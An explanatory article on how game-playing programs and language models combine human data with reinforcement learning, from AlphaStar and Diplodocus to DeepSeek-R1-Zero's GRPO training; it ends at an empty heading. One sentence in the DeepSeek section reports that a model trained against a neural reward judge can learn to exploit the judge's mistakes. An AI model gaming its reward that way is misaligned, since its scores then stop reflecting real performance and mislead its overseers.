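AlphaGo Zero could start from random play partly because the scoring rules used in training give every game of Go a winner, self-play provides an equal opponent, a program can use the rules to simulate moves exactly, and looking ahead improves almost any policy.

Many games lack at least one of these properties, leaving aside the separate problem of cooperating with people. Systems have still learned some of these games from scratch, but in others, a system trained without the human data could barely play.

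### StarCraft II: human games from start to finish

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A player loses when all their buildings are gone, which is unlikely to happen if both players act at random. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system from 2019, used no tree search. It had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game took thousands of actions over roughly ten minutes.

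Good strategies are hard to find even after the first wins. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training steers it away from aircraft before it learns to use them well. Doing so takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation almost never produces.

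*StarCraft II* (2017) presented the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning and predicted that human replays would "bootstrap or complement reinforcement learning". AlphaStar used them for both. It first imitated 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, and then 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players.

During the reinforcement learning that followed, human data continued to shape training in three ways:

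- AlphaStar paid a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy.
- In some games, it received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay. The strategy consisted of the first 20 units and buildings the player made, plus a summary of what they built over the whole game.
- AlphaStar also trained against "exploiters", programs whose job was to find weaknesses in the main players. Many of these periodically restarted from the imitation policy.

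AlphaStar needed the exploiters because a program does not always improve by playing an equal opponent. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so a program that plays only its latest version can cycle through these strategies without getting better. AlphaStar therefore trained in a "league" of current and past AI players. After 44 days it ranked above 99.8% of human players.

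Vinyals and colleagues also measured what each use of human data added, in shorter training runs:

| Human data used | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from an imitation start | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

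On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418, and its "Elite" opponent scores 603. Without human data, AlphaStar scored below the "Very Easy" opponent.

Reinforcement learning that started from imitation ended only 84 points above imitation alone, while adding the penalty gained another 380. The human games were more useful as a guide throughout trial and error than as a starting point for it.

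These runs used one map and one of the game's three races, and stopped after 10^10 steps. At the training speed the paper reports, each player in the full league processed nearly twenty times as many steps. The researchers also removed the human data without replacing it with another aid, such as partial credit for building an army. The score of 149 therefore shows how much this particular system relied on human games, but not whether another design could learn StarCraft without them. Since then, no system trained from scratch seems to have matched AlphaStar in the full game.

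### Dota 2: the designers' knowledge in place of human games

Dota 2 looks about as hard to learn from scratch, but OpenAI Five did so by self-play, without ever imitating a human game, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, and a typical step allows between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions.

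OpenAI Five did have a lot of other help. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a *shaped reward*, which rewarded events along the way, such as collecting resources, as well as victory. They wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and they report that the extra signals were important for successful training. OpenAI Five therefore used human knowledge of which events are worth pursuing, whereas AlphaStar learned from examples of human play.

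Hand-written scripts determined which items the characters bought and in what order, and controlled the courier that delivered them. The system played with 17 of the game's 117 characters and without certain items. It received the game's state as lists of numbers, so it did not have to learn to interpret images.

Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 7 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, over ten months. According to the team, it lasted 25 times as long as AlphaGo's training and used a network 20 times as large. The trained system won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public, although its opponents abandoned more than 3,000 of those before the end.

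OpenAI Five shows that a system can learn a long, complex game with hidden information without starting from human examples. How much such examples would have helped is unknown, because the team reports no version that started from human games. OpenAI Five also can't be fairly compared with AlphaStar, which played without simplified rules and had limits on its view of the map and how fast it could act.

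In Generals.io, a smaller online strategy game, each player tries to capture the other's base on a grid where most cells are hidden. An earlier program that imitated expert replays and used shaped rewards reached the top 25 on the game's leaderboard. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that started from random parameters and received rewards only for winning.

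On a full-sized map this didn't work, because random players rarely came across the opponent's base. The team began instead with bases only two to six cells apart, where an accidental capture is far more likely. They moved the bases further apart each time the policy beat a random player in at least 60% of games, until the distance reached 17 to 28 cells. Salimans and Chen had used a similar method in Montezuma's Revenge, starting near the end of a human demonstration, but in Generals.io the team could construct an easy start from the rules alone.

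After seven days on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Besides using no human data, it differed from its predecessor in other ways, including its network and a simulator that can run over 40 million turns a second. Games that take as much computation as StarCraft II can't run nearly that fast, so the result may not carry over to them. But it does show that a system can learn without human examples even in a game with the sparse reward, hidden map and real-time play that make StarCraft difficult.

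### Stratego: an opponent whose pieces are hidden

Stratego has equal opponents and exact rules, but the kind of search that AlphaGo Zero relied on doesn't work for it. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. A program therefore has to choose moves without seeing the full position, and the value of a bluff depends on what the opponent expects.

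Good play also has to be unpredictable, which causes trouble for ordinary self-play. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, the first then switches to tails, and so on forever. The players need a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither can improve on by changing alone. Here, both should choose at random.

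DeepNash, from Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, learned Stratego from scratch and without any search. To stop the circling, it changed the reward for each action a to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a fixed reference policy and η sets the strength of the correction. If η is 0.2 and the policy has raised an action's probability from the reference's 10% to 90%, the action loses about 0.44 of reward. When the opponent strays from its own reference, the player gains by the same rule.

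With this correction, learning settles on one policy instead of cycling between policies. That policy is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the program makes it the new reference and starts again. In the idealised version of the method, repeating these steps provably leads to an equilibrium.

AlphaStar and DeepNash were both trained with a penalty that held the policy close to a reference. AlphaStar's reference came from people, while DeepNash's came from its own earlier training. The penalties served partly different purposes, since AlphaStar's kept human strategies in use so that training could explore them and DeepNash's kept self-play stable. Still, DeepNash shows that something other than human play can provide stability.

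In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and reached third place on the site's all-time list. It played at an expert level but below the best humans, so for a time it seemed possible that learning from scratch had reached a limit in games like Stratego.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) removed that doubt in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, also started from scratch, and it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It trained on 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, and its computing bill was a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of DeepNash's.

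Ataraxos also brought search back. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples many possible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays each candidate move forward under them and shifts probability towards the moves that turn out well. Hidden information had made Stratego hard to play well because suitable methods were lacking, and Sokota and colleagues overcame this without any human games.

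### Minecraft: three routes to a diamond

Minecraft has no opponent in its standard single-player form, so self-play can't supply early successes. Players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, they must first chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, and so on. Three systems have obtained diamonds, although their tasks differed slightly. One learned partly from a large amount of human data, one used no human data, and one learned only from human data.

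Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used Minecraft videos that people had posted online. These videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The team paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used about 2,000 hours of this play to train a network to infer the actions from the images. Inferring an action is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also use the frames that follow the action. The team then used the network to label the actions in 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to imitate them.

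The resulting policy could chop trees and sometimes make a crafting table, but it averaged 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After a second round of imitation on videos of the early game, Baker and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item on the way. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made the pickaxe in 12% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%.

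When the same reinforcement learning started from random parameters, the system earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, although logs are normally the first item collected. The controls explain much of this failure. The system acted 20 times a second with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and breaking one log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions. A random policy that attacks half the time would do that about once in 10^18 tries, even if it were already facing a tree.

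As in AlphaStar, the system still needed the human data during trial and error. Without a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, it got no further than collecting wood and making crafting tables. The researchers think it forgot skills it had learned from videos, such as using a furnace, before it got far enough for those skills to earn rewards.

DreamerV3, by contrast, found diamonds in Minecraft with no human recordings (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). It uses its own experience to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then improves its policy on imagined sequences that the model generates. This is a little like MuZero, which also learns its own model, but DreamerV3 does not search through possible futures when it acts.

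DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all ten training runs. But its version of the game was easier to learn from nothing than the one Baker and colleagues used. It could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu, and because of a change to how blocks break, it didn't have to hold a key down for long. It also had 30 minutes per episode and received one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond.

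Under the same conditions, several other algorithms also learned from scratch to get as far as an iron pickaxe, well beyond where the from-scratch policy in *Video PreTraining* got stuck. The simpler controls and the milestones therefore seem to explain much of the early progress. None of these other algorithms found a diamond, so the end of the sequence seems to have depended on the world model.

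Dreamer 4, by contrast, never practised in the game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its world model learned from recordings of people playing. The system then learned to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, which take more than 20,000 actions to reach a diamond. A penalty again kept the policy near the one it had learned by imitation.

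| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Diamond pickaxe in 10 minutes | Diamond in 30 minutes | Diamond |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified actions | Mouse and keyboard |
| Human recordings | 70,000 hours of video, plus about 2,000 hours with recorded actions | None | About a hundredth as much |
| Practice in the game | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps | None |
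| Result | Pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20% | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes | First diamonds from recordings alone |

DreamerV3 needed about 1/140 as much practice as Video PreTraining. It trained for nine days on one graphics processor, while the imitation stage of Video PreTraining alone took nine days on 720 older ones. Starting from human data therefore didn't save practice or computation here, but it reached a harder goal and found diamonds far more often. DreamerV3's success rate was still rising when training stopped.

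In Dreamer 4, the system learned from the recordings both which actions were good and how Minecraft works, whereas in Go the rules already provide the second kind of knowledge. The world model could learn most of this from videos without recorded actions, plus a small amount of video with them. Hafner and colleagues ruled out practice because it is often slow or unsafe for a robot in the physical world. In such a setting, human recordings can provide the first successes and also take the place of a simulator.

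### Montezuma's Revenge: finding the way without a guide

Montezuma's Revenge has a simulator but no opponent, and the first reward comes only after the character has climbed ladders, jumped across gaps, avoided an enemy and picked up a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, a standard method for Atari games, still scored 0 after 200 million frames. Tree search like that used in Go also scores 0, according to *Go-Explore* (2019). Looking ahead only helps if the search reaches a reward or a value function guides it towards one, and neither happens at the start.

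Salimans and Chen solved this problem with a single human demonstration. The alternative is to explore more systematically, for example by giving the program extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a program with this extra reward visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms in 50 million frames, compared with 2 for the same program without it.

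Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there, so it doesn't have to repeat a lucky sequence of jumps by chance. The 2019 version could go back by reloading a saved state of the game. Once Go-Explore has found a high-scoring route, it trains a policy using its own route as the demonstration, much as Salimans and Chen trained one using a human demonstration.

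Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points this way. When the researchers gave it information about the game that was easy to provide, such as the character's location and the keys it held, the average rose to 666,474. Salimans and Chen's system, with one human demonstration, scored 74,500. The results come from separate experiments, but one demonstration seems to have helped more than systematic exploration alone and less than exploration guided by a few hints. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore can score well above the human record of 1.2 million. The researchers first had to fix a bug in the game software that made the score overflow at a million, a total no earlier program had reached.

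### What separates the cases

The programs that learned without human data had some way to earn informative rewards early. In Stratego this was self-play, in Dota 2 self-play with shaped rewards, in Generals.io bases placed close together, and in Montezuma's Revenge an archive of places to return to. Complexity doesn't predict which systems needed human data. Programs learned Stratego and Dota 2 without it, although Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go and Dota 2 has longer games than StarCraft II. Human data made the largest measured difference in AlphaStar and Video PreTraining, where early success was rare and the from-scratch runs had no adequate substitute.

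Both those comparisons removed the human data and left the rest of the design almost unchanged. A team that had planned to work without human data might have simplified the controls, as in DreamerV3, or started with easier games, as in Generals.io. The reports on OpenAI Five, DeepNash and DreamerV3 include no matching version that began with imitation, so we can't tell from them how much practice imitation would have saved.

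Most of the substitutes for human data also came from people. Someone had to know that resources matter in Dota 2, or that making a wooden pickaxe is a step towards getting a diamond in Minecraft. The 12 milestones in DreamerV3's reward outline how a person would solve the task, without specifying the actions. Self-play depends least on this kind of knowledge, but it requires a competitive game.

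AlphaStar and Video PreTraining also needed human data after reinforcement learning began. Both improved much more when a penalty kept them near human behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, because without it the policy can lose a skill that is rewarded only late in a game before that skill leads to any reward. Go-Explore addresses a related problem by keeping an archive of the places it has reached, so that it can return to them even when its current behaviour would not get there.

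## Is human data needed when the task involves people?

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human data made rewards easier to find, so better exploration might replace it. Cooperating with people is a different problem, because a program can earn perfect rewards when it plays with copies of itself and still fail when paired with a person.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In matching pennies, for example, a player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. With enough computing power, self-play can find such a strategy without any data about people.

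*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows how this changes when the players share a goal. In the paper's competitive example, the program chooses a branch worth 3 points against best play, and a human mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative example, it chooses a branch worth 8 points if the partner also plays well, and a human mistake leaves them both with 1.

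Coordination can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or keep right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. A program trains against a copy of itself, and both choose right with probability p. Choosing right then earns p on average, and choosing left earns 1 − p. If the random starting parameters set p at 0.52, right earns slightly more, and training raises p until the program always keeps right. If p starts at 0.48, the program ends up always keeping left.

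Each program scores a perfect 1 when it drives with a copy of itself, but the one that keeps right scores 0 in Britain. More computing would not help, because training has already reached the highest possible score. The program is missing one bit of information, which is the side that local drivers use. The rules of the game don't specify the side, but the program could learn it by watching one British driver.

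Keeping left is a *convention*. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises it, as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among several alternatives. Self-play also creates conventions, but which one can depend on chance. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a tiny cooperative card game. The runs settled on different conventions, and players with different conventions failed to coordinate.

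### Diplomacy without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need temporary allies to make progress. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Two willing allies can therefore fail if they choose different targets. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to infer each other's plans from their moves.

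In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA from random parameters. Like AlphaZero, it has policy and value networks that learn from its own search. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions on a turn, so the search considers a small set of candidates for each player and looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium among them. It finds new candidates by changing the orders of neighbouring units in actions that already look good.

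In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% of the available points over 26 games against five leading players, or 78% after correcting for luck. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games. The guarantee against every opponent requires an exact equilibrium, which DORA, like KataGo, only approximates.

DORA did much worse in the full seven-player game. One copy of DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, scored 11.0% of the points. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

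Weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's low score, because one SearchBot playing with six copies of DORA scored only 1.1%. DORA also did poorly with programs trained by the same method from a different random start. A single copy from one run scored 7.5% among six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. These results suggest that each run had developed its own conventions. The full-game DORA also had a smaller network than the two-player version, which may explain part of its low score.

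Starting from human games helped, but the benefit faded as self-play continued. The best version started from networks trained on human games and kept using the original human policy to propose moves during self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could also change the proposals, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%. Nothing in the reward preserved human conventions, so self-play gradually moved away from them.

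### A penalty for leaving human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this drift with a penalty. In their program, Diplodocus, each player's policy π aims to maximise

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ).

Here u is the expected score given what the other players do, and τ is a fixed policy trained to imitate people. The KL term is the average of log(π(a) / τ(a)) over actions sampled from π, and λ sets the size of the penalty. DeepNash's penalty had a similar form, but its reference policy came from self-play.

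Suppose that in some position people support an ally 90% of the time and attack alone 10% of the time. The penalty is 0.11λ for always supporting and 2.30λ for always attacking alone. If λ is 0.1, always attacking alone has to raise the expected score by more than about 0.22 to be the better of these two policies. If λ is 0.0001, it has to raise the score by only about 0.00022.

Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using a range of λ values, usually from 0.0001 to 0.1. Higher values keep the predicted players close to human habits, while lower values let them mainly pursue points. For its own moves after the first turn, Diplodocus uses 0.0001, so it can respond almost optimally to players it predicts will behave like people. Self-play training also includes the penalty, so the value function learns how positions turn out among such players.

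The researchers compared programs with the same network design in games against a mixed pool of other programs:

| Use of human data | Program | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | DORA | 13% |
| Human start only | DNVI | 15% |
| Human start, and human policy proposes moves during training | DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| Training against a fixed imitation of people | BRBot | 18% |
| Penalty for departing from human play | Diplodocus, two versions | 28% and 29% |

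Starting from human data added only two points on its own, while the programs with the penalty scored about twice as much as DORA. Diplodocus also used a different search in these games, but it kept a large lead over DORA and DNVI in a separate test where they all used the same search.

The team then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. The standard errors were about four points, so the results don't show whether Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players, but DORA was well behind.

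AlphaStar used a similar penalty mainly to help it explore. But no amount of exploring by self-play can reveal which of several equally good conventions people use.

### Cicero and the messages between players

Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. To build it, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues took a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

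A model that only imitates messages can write a plausible proposal that doesn't fit any good plan. The team therefore labelled each training message with an *intent*, meaning the moves the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. During a game, a planning program chooses the intent, the language model writes a message to match, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would hurt Cicero's position. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

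Incoming messages also affect the planning. If England offers to withdraw a fleet, the human-imitation policy gives that move a higher probability. The planner then checks whether England would gain more by breaking the promise. For this it uses a value function trained by self-play with the same kind of penalty as in Diplodocus. The self-play games had no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation.

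In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero learned English from human text and learned how players usually respond to one another from human games. Self-play improved its strategy within the limits set by this human data.

### Hanabi and the trouble with strangers

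Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give a limited number of hints about colours or numbers and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. Because hints are scarce, good partners use each one to convey more than its literal meaning.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained programs that averaged 23.97 points with their usual partners but 2.52 with partners trained in separate runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one program and "play your second card" to the other.

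The Other-Play method needs no human data. It randomly renames the colours for each player separately in every training game, so a private code such as "blue means discard" stops working. For the same kind of program, the average score with separately trained partners rose from 2.52 to 15.32.

The researchers also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club. People averaged 15.75 points with a stronger version of the program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so programs can develop common conventions that people don't share.

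Hu and colleagues explain Other-Play with a game in which two strangers must choose the same lever out of ten. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and a stranger will probably have picked a different one. Other-Play chooses the tenth, the only lever that both players can identify without having met. On the narrow road, however, only the local drivers' behavior distinguishes left from right.

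Other-Play therefore removes some arbitrary conventions but can't supply the ones people have adopted. Its score with people was still well below the roughly 24 it reached with a copy of itself. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) called coordination with people an open challenge. They released 3,079 human games of Hanabi to encourage methods that need only a little human data.

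### Overcooked and training with varied partners

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play made programs inflexible. One used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a study of 60 participants, programs trained with a model that imitated people worked better with real people than those trained by self-play.

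Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether varied artificial partners could do the same job. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 programs by self-play from different random starts. Save each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gives 96 partners.
2. Train a new program with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new program has to adapt to them.

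The different starts lead to different conventions, and the early versions stand in for people who don't yet play well. In a study with 114 people, teams with this program delivered more soup than teams with a self-play program or one trained with a human model. Participants also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the program trained with a human model.

Including unskilled partners in the pool more than doubled the number of soups delivered per game in a test with a simulated person, from 4.7 with only fully trained partners to 10.6 with the full method.

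So a program can learn to work with people without training on human data, at least in this game. But the human model it beat had learned from very little data, half of five recorded games per kitchen, and a better model might have reversed the result. Human data also influenced the design, because the researchers used a simulated person, trained on the other half of the recordings, to help them choose between programs.

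Overcooked also has few conventions to learn. In some kitchens, the main choice is whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. A pool of 32 partners can easily cover both directions, and a program can recognise which one its partner has chosen once the partner starts moving. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool.

Varied self-play can also miss things people do for reasons outside the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though that takes longer. Partners trained to maximise the score never do this, so a program trained with these partners disrupts the person's plan. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a model of possible partners on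 simulated players and then adjusting it with a small amount of human data.

### Learning people's language

The meanings of words are conventions too, but a language has far more possible conventions than a kitchen does. A language with 100 words for 100 meanings could pair them in about 10^158 ways, so no pool of artificial partners could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Identifying the pairing that people use would take about 525 bits of information, compared with one bit for which side of the road they drive on.

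A system that has to talk with people therefore needs information from people at some point, but not necessarily at the start. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues got their best results by starting with self-play and gradually introducing the human model. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed showing a program ten games played by its new teammates just before it joined them. A practical reason to learn language early is that a system can't practise on problems written in English until it can read them.

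A system that starts with human language can stop using it clearly, because reinforcement learning that rewards only results can change conventions the system has already learned. Such training changed conventions in Diplomacy and made the reasoning of the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero hard to read. A system that began with human text may therefore still need human data or judgements later in training.

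People can also describe a convention instead of demonstrating it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models receive written conventions from the H-group, a community of Hanabi players, and write programs to play with unfamiliar partners that follow the same conventions. The description can replace recorded games, but only because the models have already learned to read by training on human text.

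## How do language models combine human text with reinforcement learning?

A language model's training begins with imitation on a far larger scale than in any of the game programs. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, learned from 14.8 trillion *tokens* (words and word fragments), about half a million times the 30 million positions in AlphaGo's human data. Each token gives the model the same kind of update that a human move gave AlphaGo's imitation policy.

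Learning spelling and grammar improves a model's predictions, but some predictions require more than that. After "3x = 21, so x =", the model needs some algebra to put most of its probability on 7. Web pages and books contain worked solutions, computer programs, arguments and corrections of earlier mistakes, and the same update trains the model on all of them.

A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly. Web pages sometimes list exam questions without answers, so a base model given one question may respond with another. It also learns to reproduce common mistakes, as AlphaGo's imitation policy did. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks rewards correct answers rather than likely text.

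Two older methods train a system to imitate its own successes. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced *expert iteration* in 2017 for the board game Hex. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network learns to imitate its own tree search. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar idea to language with STaR. A model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, a program keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those before trying again.

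OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made reasoning models widely known. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits o1 with showing that training a model to reason for longer and using more computation per answer could raise scores in mathematics and programming. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, so DeepSeek's report on its own models is a better guide to the method.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

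DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base model. It skipped *supervised fine-tuning*, the usual next stage, in which a model imitates a small set of chosen examples. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but that system started from random parameters.

The practice questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check the answer to each. The 26,000 mathematics questions included no proofs, because DeepSeek could not reliably check them automatically. Each question came with a short template describing an assistant that thinks before it answers and puts its reasoning and answer between separate markers. The base model had already learned enough English to use this instruction, which a network with random parameters could not have followed.

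Training used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r. A correct result earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and a second reward of equal weight checks that the answer uses the markers.
3. Each reward becomes an *advantage*, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's 16 rewards.
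4. The model's parameters move in the direction A × ∇ log π(answer | question), which makes better-than-average answers more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable.

Suppose all 16 answers use the markers and 4 are correct. The marker reward is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the advantages. Without it, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. A correct answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers are correct, rising to +3.87 if there is only one.

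The advantage applies to every token in an answer, and the reward does not assess the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team did not use a neural network to judge these answers because, in long training runs, the model can learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

Unlike AlphaGo, GRPO has no value function and instead compares each answer's score with the group's average. For a long written solution, a value function would have to predict from the first few lines whether the final answer will be right, even though the model may later notice an error and start again. It would also usually be about as large as the model. In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, an older method with a value function came close to GRPO's results after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage may be that it is simpler and needs less computation.

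The full method also limits how much a batch of answers can change the model's probabilities, and it penalises the model for departing from a reference policy. AlphaStar and Diplodocus used similar penalties, but their reference policies stayed fixed on human behaviour. R1-Zero's penalty had a small coefficient, 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's movement away from human text but set no lasting limit on it.

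### When all 16 answers are wrong

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, each one equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. A question that the model always gets wrong therefore teaches it nothing, and neither does one it always gets right. (There is a small exception in R1-Zero's case. If some of the wrong answers use the markers and others don't, the model can still learn the format.)

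If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each, which makes 332,800 groups of answers. The table shows how many of these groups would contain a correct answer if the success rate never changed:

| Success rate per answer | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Groups with a success |
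| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.6% | 93% | About 311,000 |
| 1% | 15% | About 49,000 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | About 5 |

The first rate is the base model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, before any reinforcement learning. A model that began with a success rate of one in a million would have had almost nothing to learn from in the whole run, even with the same method and questions.

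The 93% is somewhat optimistic, because success rates can vary between questions. If the model solved half the questions 31.2% of the time and never solved the others, its average would still be 15.6%, but only about half the groups would contain a correct answer. Also, the AIME questions were used for testing, not training.

Success rates also change during training. A model that learns from easier questions may start to solve harder ones, so a question that gives no information early in training can become useful later. R1-Zero showed this kind of progress on MATH, a collection of problems graded by difficulty. It soon reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easiest levels. On the hardest level, its accuracy started at about 55%, which gave it plenty of early successes to learn from, and rose to 90% over the course of training.

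### From 15.6% to 77.9%

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%.) The score was 86.7% when the model answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted.

The model's answers also grew much longer, although training did not directly reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens, and both the score and the typical length jumped, so part of the improvement came from giving the model more room to reason. These results do not show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those it already had.

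AIME 2024 took place before July 2024, when the base model's training data ends, so some of its questions or solutions could have been in that data. The team removed about six million mathematics texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. They acknowledge that this method can't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, CNMO, is a cleaner test because it took place after the data ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its ability.

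### What R1-Zero still took from people

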